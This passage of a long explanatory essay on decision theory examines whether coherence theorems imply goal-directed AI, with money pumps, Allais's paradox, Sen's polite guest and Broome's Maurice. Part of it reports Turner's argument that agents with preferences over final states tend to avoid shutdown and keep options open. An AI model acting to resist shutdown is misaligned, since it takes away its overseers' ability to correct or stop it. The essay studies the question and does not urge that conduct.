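A simpler trick gives every history the same utility, say 0. All 128 policies then have an expected utility of 0, and so does any policy that tosses a coin before each press, so every one of them maximises expected utility.

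Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions that a creature twitching on the ground could still be maximising utility if it is indifferent between all outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* singles out the same case in a setting where only the final state of the world has value. Such indifference corresponds to a constant utility function, which explains nothing because it fits any behaviour equally well. Shah's function at least makes the observed history better than the alternatives.

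The trick also shows the difference between *maximising* a function and having preferences that the function *represents*. A woman who strictly prefers the left of two identical cups, and takes it, maximises a constant utility function. But that function represents indifference between the cups, and she prefers the left one. So even if every behaviour maximises some utility function, it doesn't follow that every preference has a utility function that represents it.

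### What histories do not rescue

When the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms still apply, but to preferences over histories. Someone might prefer LLL to LLR, LLR to LRL, and LRL to LLL. No utility function can represent these preferences, just as none could represent the cycle among the three cups.

We wouldn't find this out by watching her use the machine once. If she presses left, left, right, we learn at most that she ranks LLR above the other seven histories. That choice fits 7!, or 5,040, strict rankings of the eight, and we have no evidence about which of them she has, or whether her attitudes to the other seven form a ranking at all. Shah makes a similar point when he asks whether his construction deprives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of content. He says that when no chance is involved, the axioms require little beyond transitivity, which we can always satisfy by ranking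 the history the agent chose above those it didn't.

The other axioms apply again once we consider lotteries between histories. The derivation showing that no utility function represents Allais's preferences didn't depend on the prizes being money. If we replace 500 million, 100 million and nothing with three button histories and keep his probabilities, the same subtraction shows that no utility function over those histories has expected values that match the preferences. Similarly, no utility function can give a coin toss between two histories a higher expected utility than both of them, for the same reason that none could in the case of the parent with one car and two children.

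So Shah's construction covers what an agent does in the situations it meets, but not every preference the agent might have between the histories, let alone between gambles on them.

### The money pump and the round trip

Coherence arguments usually begin with circular preferences. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She has a slice with mushrooms and pays you a penny to swap it for one with pineapple. She then accepts a free swap for onions, and another for mushrooms. She now has the slice she began with and one penny less, and you can repeat the trades to take more of her money.

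This is a *money pump*. Yudkowsky calls her conduct a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy does strictly better. If she had refused every trade, she would have had the same slice and kept the penny.

The argument depends on her wanting the penny. Yudkowsky replies that the penny can stand for anything the trades use up, such as time. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot of time taking taxis between them.

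A less obvious assumption is that the slice she ends with is the same outcome as the slice she started with. Grace compares her to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back. The traveller ends up where she began with less money, as in a money pump, but she wanted to spend time in Paris and then come home. The pizza trader may likewise value the round trip itself. If "swap three times, pay a penny, end with mushrooms" has a higher utility for her than "keep the mushrooms", she has done as well as she could.

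If we defend her this way, we can no longer say that her preferences are circular. The woman who wants the round trip has a preference about sequences of trades, and her preferences among toppings no longer explain what she does. We can test whether she wants the round trip by telling her, before the first swap, that no other offers will follow. If she was paying for the whole trip, she should now refuse. If she still pays for pineapple, and on other days pays for onions when she has pineapple and for mushrooms when she has onions, she wasn't after the round trip.

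Even then, her behaviour alone doesn't show that her preferences are circular. On each of the three days she could keep her slice or swap it, which gives six histories, and none of them is an option on more than one day. We can therefore rank the three swaps above the three refusals without contradiction. To find a circle, we must also assume that pineapple she got by a swap is the same outcome for her as pineapple she had all along. She could tell us that it is, but we can't infer it from her trades.

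Yudkowsky's essay allows for this. After showing that trades should fit consistent prices, he adds that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". His argument applies once the agent has decided which things she wants and which of them she counts as alike.

### A more interesting list of outcomes

A later review, posted as a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, objected to Shah on the same basis. The reviewer agreed that we can model any system as an expected utility maximiser, but only by choosing a trivial notion of what counts as an outcome or a resource. With a better choice, the theorems have consequences that could turn out to be false. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited resources, and we can check whether it uses them efficiently.

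An example in Yudkowsky's essay shows how much it matters what counts as an outcome. A hospital administrator named Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible, counting every life the same. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. Even if he objects to putting a price on life, his purchases should be consistent with some price per life, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget. This criticism depends on treating lives as interchangeable and money as worthless in itself. If Robert's outcomes were complete histories, he might prefer the history in which he buys exactly those things, and nobody could show that he had wasted money.

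In his replies, Shah accepted this for particular systems, where it is often obvious what the limited resources are. He also accepted that expected utility maximisation has content if we know what a system would do in situations it doesn't actually meet. But he said the argument he was criticising isn't about a particular system. It starts only from the assumption that a machine is intelligent, which doesn't tell us what the machine counts as a resource. On this reading, he and the reviewer hardly disagree. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) also judged Shah broadly right but found the issue more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions his own discussion relied on.

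The usual alternative to counting histories is to count *states*, snapshots of the world at one time. The AI researcher Alex Turner compared the two in August 2021. We can illustrate his comparison with the button machine. Suppose that if the first press is on the left, the remaining two presses decide which of four lamps comes on. If the first press is on the right, the machine shuts down, and the agent can still press the buttons but nothing happens. The five possible final states are the four lamps and "off".

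There are 120 ways to reassign the places in any strict ranking of those five states. In 96 of them, or four fifths, the favourite state is one of the lamps, so the agent should press left and keep the machine running. If the agent ranks the eight histories instead, its favourite begins with left in exactly half the reassignments, because four histories begin with left and four with right. Turner concluded that coherent preferences over states are some evidence that an agent will want to survive and keep its options open, in the kinds of setting his theorems cover, whereas coherent preferences over histories are no evidence about its behaviour.

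The result depends on giving every reassignment equal weight. Nobody chooses an AI system's preferences at random, and a designer might prefer "off". Snapshots also leave out things people care about. When the traveller gets home, her state differs from that of someone who stayed there mainly in her money and memories, so a function of final states can assign value to the trip only through those differences. Shah objects more generally that functions over states can't capture everything we are interested in. He sees no reason to assume from the start that an AI system would have one.

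*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), a paper on when a goal amounts to collecting reward, takes a middle course. It starts from preferences over histories, so its outcomes are as fine-grained as Shah's. It then adds an axiom that covers several standard ways of totalling reward over time, and this axiom gives the result its content.

### Whether coherence still exerts a force

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but still thinks coherence arguments tell us something about behaviour. Shah's objection is about what follows logically from coherence. An observation can be compatible with a hypothesis and still make it much less likely, so coherence could make some behaviours much less likely even though it rules none out.

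Grace adds that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Suppose Alex, the twitching creature, has internal preferences that don't favour these twitches. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though an observer could have kept interpreting the twitching as coherent. She compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect the second car to drive off eventually.

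Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership whose only extra is morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for roughly what he could have had for $5. We could suppose that the program wanted that exact sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is losing money that it wants to keep, so both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

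Grace guesses that such changes will usually leave an agent with preferences close to its original ones, but less conflicted. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. Settling on one rate wastes less, and an agent that wastes less pursues its goals more effectively. She therefore expects pressure towards coherence to be, on average, pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

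Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still favour Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also requires preferences that exist separately from behaviour, which Shah doubts the twitching robot has. He notes that if we define a preference by what a thing would choose with plenty of time to think, it is hard to say why a thermostat or a rock has none. Grace also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to change. The pizza trader lost a penny, but she regarded each exchange as an improvement or at least a fair bargain. If the loss gives her a reason to change her preferences, those preferences give her an equally good reason to accept the loss.

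A more practical point in Grace's favour is the space needed to store an arbitrary policy. Two buttons pressed three times required seven table entries, but 300 presses would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can build a machine that stores a patternless policy of that length. The twitching robot is still possible, because it needs only a random number generator connected to its motors. But any machine we can build has a short description, and Shah himself expects that a machine with an explicitly written utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

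### Whether there are coherence theorems

Shah grants that coherence arguments lead to expected utility but denies that expected utility leads to goals. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the first claim. People in AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with four axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

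The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions that might be false. Thornley focuses on completeness. Jane, the electrician who has no ranking of singing and being an astronaut, also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has an offer to be a singer with a $100 bonus. She swaps it for a job as an astronaut, since she doesn't prefer either, and for the same reason swaps that for a job as a singer with no bonus, losing $100.

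Unlike the pizza trader, who strictly preferred each new slice, Jane could have refused either swap without acting against her preferences. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up singing with the bonus, she then wouldn't take singing without it. He argues that this rule protects her from every pump aimed at the gaps in her preferences and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work out in advance what she would do at each stage.

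The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an advanced machine could have preference gaps like Jane's and follow a rule like hers, money pumps give us little reason to expect it to maximise expected utility. A commenter on Thornley's post replied that its title is wrong, because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. The objection to the title is about terminology. It is fair to ask for a stronger case, though the burden of proof seems to lie at least as much on anyone who claims that completeness is unavoidable.

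Thornley finds expected utility too demanding to take for granted, while Shah finds it too easy to satisfy. Their conclusions are compatible because they concern different things. Jane's behaviour, like anyone's, maximises a utility function over histories, but no utility function over careers can represent her preferences over careers, because those preferences have a gap.

### Whether training removes odd preferences

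The dispute recently resumed in the comments under Shah's post, where Yudkowsky wrote that the objection misses how the argument was meant to work. Someone with circular preferences among apples, bananas and cherries will lose three cents in three trades. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a system for its results and adjust it to earn more. Almost any such training that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles, and natural selection does much the same to animals. An agent could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades above all else, but training would remove that preference.

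Another commenter answered that this argument makes two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes in the ordinary sense of how things turn out, and that a highly competent agent of that kind will behave in the ways people fear. Shah claimed only that the first needs support, since an agent might competently satisfy a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. Training could provide that support, and the commenter agreed that developers already train systems for their results. But that premise about developers doesn't follow from the axioms.

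Others in the thread argued over whether "coherence arguments" should include claims about training, but the label matters little. In 2018 Shah had already set aside the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and said he was disputing only the inference from intelligence alone to goal-directedness. His defenders and Yudkowsky can therefore agree that training favours agents that are good at bringing about results.

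Training can penalise a circle only if the circle worsens something that the grade measures. If the developers of the lamp machine grade only which lamp comes on, and two sequences of presses light the same lamp, a system that prefers one of those sequences will score as well as a system that doesn't. One commenter imagined a play stock market for a class of teenagers who don't care about finishing with the most pretend money but would love to see the price reach 666. They would pass up many easy profits. Someone else replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that the pupils who traded consistently would then set the prices. That would happen if pupils who ran out of money had to stop trading, which depends on the rules of the game.

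## Saving the axioms by describing outcomes more finely

Counting whole histories as outcomes is an extreme form of *redescription*. When a preference that looks sensible violates an axiom, decision theorists often add a detail to the description of the outcomes so that the preference no longer violates it. Their redescriptions are more modest than Shah's construction, because the added detail is something the person plausibly cares about, such as good manners or regret.

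### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known example in 1993. A host offers a guest a plate with a small, a medium and a large piece of cake. The guest takes the medium piece because she thinks it rude to take the largest. If the plate had held only the small and medium pieces, she would have taken the small one for the same reason.

Her choices break *contraction consistency*, also known as property alpha, which says that if someone chooses an item from a menu, she should still choose it after other items are removed. No utility function over the three pieces can represent her choices, because medium would need a higher number than small to fit the first choice and a lower number to fit the second. Baccelli and Mongin regard contraction consistency as more basic than transitivity. Someone with circular preferences has a settled preference between any two things, whereas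 the guest's ranking of small and medium depends on what else is on the plate.

We can repair this by including in each outcome what she leaves for the next person. On the plate of two, her options are "small for me, medium for him" and "medium for me, small for him". On the plate of three, taking the medium piece means "medium for me, small or large for him", which is a different outcome, so the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one. Contraction consistency only applies when one menu contains the other, so her choices satisfy it vacuously.

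Another repair is to describe the pieces by rank alone, so that she takes "the second-largest" both times. Baccelli and Mongin count the condition as vacuous here too, but that seems wrong, because a menu of "second-largest" and "largest" is part of a menu of "smallest", "second-largest" and "largest". The condition therefore applies, and she meets it. But this description leaves out the pieces' sizes. If she could choose between two plates, she might prefer the second-largest piece of the bigger cake, and we couldn't express that. Once we put the sizes back, the two menus share no options and the condition is vacuous again.

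In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. She would learn something about her host from the offer of cocaine, so "tea" becomes "tea with a man who keeps cocaine in the house". Sen wanted to show that we can't judge whether choices are rational from their form alone, without knowing what the person is trying to do. Those who redescribe the outcomes accept his account of her motives and use it to defend the formal condition he was attacking.

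### Nothing, with regret

The same repair works on Allais's choices, which no utility function over sums of money can represent. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered balls decides the prizes, in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

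Savage's theory has an axiom much like independence, the *sure-thing principle*. If two options give the same outcome on some of the balls, replacing that shared outcome with another in both options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Allais's two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share on balls 12 to 100. His agent takes the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, and so breaks this principle too.

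If she took the riskier option in the first choice and drew ball 11, she would regret having given up a certain 100 million. In the second choice, she could console herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. If we describe the outcome of ball 11 as "nothing, with regret" in the first choice and plain "nothing" in the second, the riskier options no longer match on balls 1 to 11. The sure-thing principle then doesn't apply to the pair of choices, so she can't violate it.

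A utility function can then represent them. Give nothing a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 10, 500 million a utility of 12, and "nothing, with regret" a utility of −20. In the first choice, the safer option has an expected utility of 10 and the riskier one has

0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.9.

In the second choice, the safer option has an expected utility of 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 and the riskier one has 0.10 × 12 = 1.2. She therefore maximises expected utility by choosing as Allais recommended.

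Describing outcomes more finely can also accommodate the opposite pattern. If someone chose the riskier option in Allais's first question and the safer one in his second, we could describe the outcome as "nothing, with the thrill of having gambled" and give it a utility well above 0. Any combination of answers to the two questions can therefore fit expected utility theory.

### The charge of emptiness

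Decision theorists saw this problem early. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa, who discussed redescribing Allais's choices in 1968 but didn't endorse it, complaining that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that if nothing constrains how we interpret the outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". No one could use it to predict what people do or to identify their mistakes.

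Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson raised the same worry in 1979 about another of Savage's axioms, which requires that someone who prefers betting on rain to betting on snow when the prize is small also prefer it when the prize is large. They thought the axiom would become a tautology if we redefined the outcomes after every apparent violation. They asked for a balance between "redefining consequences to avoid a violation and letting a violation stand", which leaves open where that balance lies.

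The problem is general, because splitting an outcome in two can remove a circle of preferences whatever the options are. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", he ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences are no longer circular. We could do the same for the woman with circular preferences among three cups by splitting the left cup in two.

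Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that axioms such as transitivity bind people only in some kinds of decision. We would then have to say which kinds. Most philosophers who share the worry have instead tried to limit which differences can count as making two outcomes different.

### What the new descriptions fail to explain

Baccelli and Mongin think such limits miss the main faults, because they take each redescription as it stands. One of their objections is that redescription saves the axiom only in a logically trivial way. The charge of emptiness is about how many redescriptions are available, but this objection would hold even if "nothing, with regret" were the only new outcome anyone could add. The sure-thing principle would still survive only because it no longer applied. They compare this to a scientist who dismisses a failed test of a law by saying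 that the conditions for the law weren't met. She may be right, but she hasn't explained the result. Baccelli and Mongin want the axiom, together with the new description, to *imply* the puzzling choice.

The utilities above imply both of Allais's choices, but we picked −20 to fit them. With the other numbers fixed, any value below −10 would have worked, and our only reason for picking one in that range was that it fit the choices.

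They also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. Someone prone to regret would feel it too if she took the safer option and drew one of the first ten balls, because she would have missed 500 million. The usual redescription ignores this regret, but whether she chooses as Allais recommended depends on how the regrets balance. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, make the same point about disappointment, which comes from comparing a prize with the others the same lottery could have paid. In the riskier option of the first choice, a person could be disappointed by winning 100 million as well as by winning nothing.

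Baccelli and Mongin's remaining complaint is that people who redescribe outcomes rarely use the detailed theories economists have built of regret, disappointment and rules of conduct. They therefore propose using the tools of decision theory to develop the feature that the redescription mentions, then checking whether the result both accounts for the choices and preserves the axiom.

### Manners and suspicion as theories

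For the polite guest, they use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a rule of conduct forbids some items on each menu and the person chooses from the rest. Contraction consistency applies only to the permitted items. When the plate holds three pieces, the rule forbids the large one, so she takes the medium piece, the best of those left. When the plate holds two, the rule forbids the medium piece. The revised condition requires her to keep choosing the medium piece only when the rule permits it, so the condition is again vacuous.

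That verdict is a little harsh, because the condition is vacuous for Sen's two plates but does constrain choices from others. Suppose she takes the second-largest of four pieces, and the host then removes the smallest. Her choice is still permitted, so she must stick to it. If she switched to a smaller piece, she would violate the revised condition, and politeness wouldn't justify the switch.

Bossert treated the tea example as a choice under uncertainty. When only tea is offered, accepting could mean tea in a respectable house or tea in one where people take cocaine. The woman prefers the respectable house to staying at home, and staying at home to the other house. She also prefers the uncertain invitation to staying at home. When cocaine is offered too, she knows which kind of house it is and stays at home. One consistent ranking explains both decisions. But the uncertain invitation isn't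 on the menu that includes cocaine, so contraction consistency again rules nothing out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription passes their test imperfectly in Sen's cases. The developed theories are complete and connected to the rest of the field, but the axiom still holds only trivially.

### Regret and disappointment as theories

Redescription works less well for the Allais choices. Under a simple theory of regret, a person finds the largest regret each option could cause and chooses the option for which it is smallest. In both choices, if ball 11 is drawn, she would regret taking the riskier option, because the safer one would have paid 100. If one of the first ten balls is drawn, she would regret taking the safer option, because the riskier one would have paid 500. The other balls cause no regret. The regrets are therefore the same in both choices, so a person who follows the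 theory would choose the same option both times.

More elaborate theories that compare options ball by ball give the same result. They cannot distinguish "with regret" from "without regret", because in both choices the person who draws ball 11 could have had 100 million. The consolation that she would probably have won nothing anyway makes sense only if each lottery has its own draw. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory of regret can produce Allais's choices, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that it does so by assuming separate draws.

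Disappointment is more promising. The economist David Bell proposed reducing the utility of a prize according to how far it falls short of the lottery's average payout. The riskier option pays 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so winning nothing is much more disappointing in the first. Allais's choices follow if we average the utilities and suppose that a shortfall of 139 million reduces utility by 20 units, while shortfalls of 50 million or less barely reduce it. The calculation is then almost the same as the one for regret. Baccelli and Mongin instead combine disappointment with a very cautious rule, on which a person picks the option with the best worst case. They say that Allais's choices follow from this, but they are wrong, because a person using the rule would pick the safer option in the second choice. That option pays only 11 million on average,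 so winning nothing is less disappointing there than with the riskier one.

The theory of disappointment breaks the sure-thing principle for money, since the value of winning nothing on ball 11 depends on the prizes for the other balls. Baccelli and Mongin see a dilemma, because regret theories that compare options ball by ball satisfy the axiom but don't allow Allais's choices, while the theory of disappointment allows those choices but violates the axiom.

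Mongin and Baccelli add an argument about lotteries run in stages. We can run both of Allais's riskier options by first drawing whether the ball is among the first eleven and, if it is, playing a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Someone who reaches the gamble and loses is in the same position in both choices. What the other 89 balls would have paid no longer matters, so she seems to have no reason to feel regret in only one case. A defender could reply that people brood on what they were once sure of. But if running a lottery in stages changes how she feels about its prizes, she no longer cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes that she does.

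Baccelli and Mongin are more favourable to redescription in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 case than in the other two. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because adding yellow to both bets should make no difference. The successful treatment separates uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball is drawn.

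Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold zero, one or two black balls. We can score each bet by averaging the square roots of its chances of winning in the three cases. Red scores 0.58 and black 0.46, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, which matches what people prefer. Taking square roots lowers the score of bets whose chances are themselves uncertain. This meets Baccelli and Mongin's demand for an explanation, but it redescribes the sources of uncertainty, and the prizes remain sums of money. It also departs slightly from expected utility theory, which would average the chances themselves.

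### Outcomes that nobody can hand out

Redescribing outcomes also makes it harder to apply the theorems it is meant to protect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every mixture of the outcomes, including each outcome for certain. One redescribed outcome is "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain 100 million", which nobody can offer for certain to a person who had no 100 million to turn down.

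The difficulty also affects measurement. To check that this outcome has a utility of −20, we would ordinarily look for a lottery between it and 100 million that she likes exactly as much as getting nothing for certain. By the numbers above, that lottery gives 100 million with probability 2/3, since 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−20) = 0. But if she chooses the lottery over getting nothing for certain and loses, she has no reason for regret. The lottery we need therefore cannot exist, because losing it would not produce the outcome we are trying to measure.

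We could measure her regret more naturally by offering her a choice between 100 million for certain and a gamble on 500 million, and raising the chance of losing until she is indifferent. If we already know the utilities of the money, and she is indifferent when the chance of losing is 1/16, then "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −20. But this calculation assumes the expected utility rule. The theorem was supposed to derive that rule from her preferences, and the derivation uses the mixtures that don't exist.

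The problem is more general in Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. John Broome named this requirement the *rectangular field assumption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the theory then requires her to have preferences about an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. Savage's axioms are plausible only if outcomes include everything that matters, but adding detail to the outcomes creates more of these impossible acts.

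James Dreier has argued that preferences about impossible acts are not such an important problem. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by having people rank propositions, and only those they consider possible. However, their preferences then determine their probabilities and utilities less precisely than in Savage's theory.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, take this route. They think that anyone who labels an outcome "with regret" or "fair" and assigns it a different number should also say which facts make it different. They extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened, so that regret becomes a relation between what a person got and what she would have got by choosing otherwise. The extension also covers fairness. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, most people think it better to draw lots, because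 the patient who dies then at least had a chance. In both cases, the value of what happens depends on what could have happened. However, they conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility in the usual sense.

### Whether money was ever the right description

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects the assumption we have made so far, that sums of money and pieces of cake are the natural outcomes and everything else is an addition. People care about politeness, safety, fairness and regret as well as goods. If an outcome is supposed to include everything that matters to the agent, a list of sums of money does not correctly describe Allais's choices, and adding regret corrects the description.

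Like Shah, Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits expected utility theory if the outcomes are described finely enough. He thinks it should, since someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar attitude, on which the theory is a way of organising what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, not a standard she could fail to meet.

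He also considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want a utility function over goods that lets them derive laws of supply and demand and make predictions, while philosophers mostly want a general account of how to pursue goals given the available information. The arithmetic of Allais's case supports him. We can say that the person maximises expected utility over outcomes that include her feelings, or that she fails to maximise expected utility over money because she dislikes large disappointments. The riskier option in the first choice scores 9.9 under both descriptions.

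It is still a factual question whether a person who makes Allais's choices expects to feel regret. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, winning nothing has the same value in both of Allais's choices, but its contribution to a lottery's value depends on what else the lottery could pay. Someone who evaluates lotteries this way may expect no regret, in which case adding regret to her outcomes would fit her choices but misdescribe her reasons for them.

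The defence is also less convincing when the added feature is a moral judgement. Suppose a businesswoman thinks it permissible to open a factory with poor working conditions if the only alternative is no factory, since the workers would be better off. If she could also open a factory with good conditions, she thinks opening the poor one would be wrong, but opening none would still be permissible. The good factory would cost her too much, so she opens the poor factory when it is the only one she could open and none when both are possible, which breaks contraction consistency.

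We could say that "opening the poor factory when that is wrong" is a different option from "opening it when that is permissible", but the only other thing that has changed is the menu. If a change of menu is enough to make an option a new one, no option appears on two menus, and contraction consistency never applies. We would also lose the usual link between preference and choice, on which preferring one option to another means you would choose it if only those two were available. And someone who thinks opening the poor factory is always permissible would not recognise "opening it when that is wrong" as a possible option, so she and someone who thinks it is sometimes wrong couldn't compare their preferences over the same list.

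This isn't a problem for Schwarz's general theory, which isn't meant to predict anything. He says that if he wanted predictions, he would try keeping the expected utility rule and constraining the utility function. Richard Pettigrew has shown how to restate Buchak's theory in this form. Mongin and Baccelli prefer to keep the outcomes as they are and account for feelings in the way people evaluate them. They call it "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret on outcomes such as "nothing, with regret". Schwarz accepts that they may be right for some purposes.

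A constraint can restore some of the content that redescription removes. Suppose we require regret at losing a certain 100 million to have the same utility wherever it occurs, and we have measured it at −20. Now change the riskier option in Allais's first choice so that it pays 500 million with probability 0.20, 100 million with probability 0.79, and nothing with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 2.4 + 7.9 − 0.2 = 10.1, so she should give up the certain 100 million, which has a utility of 10. If she still refuses, she has broken either the constraint or the expected utility rule, and we can't explain her refusal by changing the utility of regret.

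## Whether rationality limits which differences an agent may care about

If we measure the value of regret once and hold it fixed, we can again draw predictions from expected utility theory, but we haven't shown that we were justified in counting regret as part of the outcome. Herb, the investor who likes Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault and hates them when it is Volkswagen, could just as carefully fix one utility for Fiat instead of Renault and another for Fiat instead of Volkswagen. To say that regret can make two outcomes different but the name of the rejected share can't, we need a rule about which differences count.

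John Broome thinks that followers of Hume can't accept such a rule. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational on its own. An *extreme* Humean thinks that no combination of preferences is irrational either, while a *moderate* Humean thinks that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Filipović describes standard decision theory as a formal version of the moderate view. Broome argues that a moderate Humean has to become extreme or stop being a Humean.

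### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he sees that as a cultured choice.

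No utility function over the three destinations can represent Maurice's preferences, yet his explanation for them makes sense. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two options. Maurice then ranks staying at home without being a coward first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home as a coward last.

Broome uses the repair against the moderate Humean. His argument runs roughly as follows:

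1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice may well be rational, but his preferences are transitive only if staying at home counts as two outcomes.
3. Anyone with circular preferences can do what Maurice did, by distinguishing an option offered against one alternative from the same option offered against another.
4. So if a person may draw any distinction she likes, and may prefer either side of it, transitivity excludes no pattern of choices.
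5. For transitivity to exclude anything, there must be some differences to which a rational person is indifferent.
6. A Humean can't accept that, because it makes some preferences irrational on their own.

We can check the third and fourth steps by counting. Of the eight ways to pick a winner from every pair of three cups, transitivity excluded two. If we instead describe each cup by what it is offered against, there are six outcomes, such as "left against middle" and "left against right", and each belongs to exactly one pair. Since no two of her answers share an outcome, they can't form a chain, so transitivity rules out none of the eight ways of answering. With ten cups there are 90 such outcomes, and describing the cups this way raises the proportion of consistent ways of answering from about one in ten million to all of them.

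Broome offers two ways of carrying out the fifth step. We can deny that "Fiat against Renault" and "Fiat against Volkswagen" are different outcomes, or we can allow that they are different and require Herb to be indifferent between them. The second way is a *rational requirement of indifference*. Either way, Herb's preferences are circular again, and Broome treats the two as essentially the same condition.

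Such a requirement restricts what a person prefers, which is not quite the same as restricting what she takes. Broome (1999) points out in *Ethics out of Economics* that a person who is indifferent between two options still takes one of them. If rationality required indifference between two identical cups, a woman could still take the left one every time, but she would break the requirement if she paid a penny to have it instead of the right one.

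### Three principles, tried on the left cup

Lara Buchak sorted the proposals for deciding when outcomes are different into three principles, which Baccelli and Mongin examine in turn.

According to Broome's principle, we should count two outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*, and a fact can be one if it makes an outcome better or worse. Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. The woman has one if the left cup is easier for her to reach. But if the cup's position makes the outcome no better or worse, taking the left cup and taking the right cup are the same outcome, so the principle rules out her preference for the left one.

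That verdict assumes a demanding sense of "rational". Baccelli and Mongin point out that the word could also mean only that a preference is consistent with the agent's other preferences. In this weaker sense, her preference for the left cup is rational, but so is Herb's preference for Fiat over Renault, and the principle no longer does what Broome wanted.

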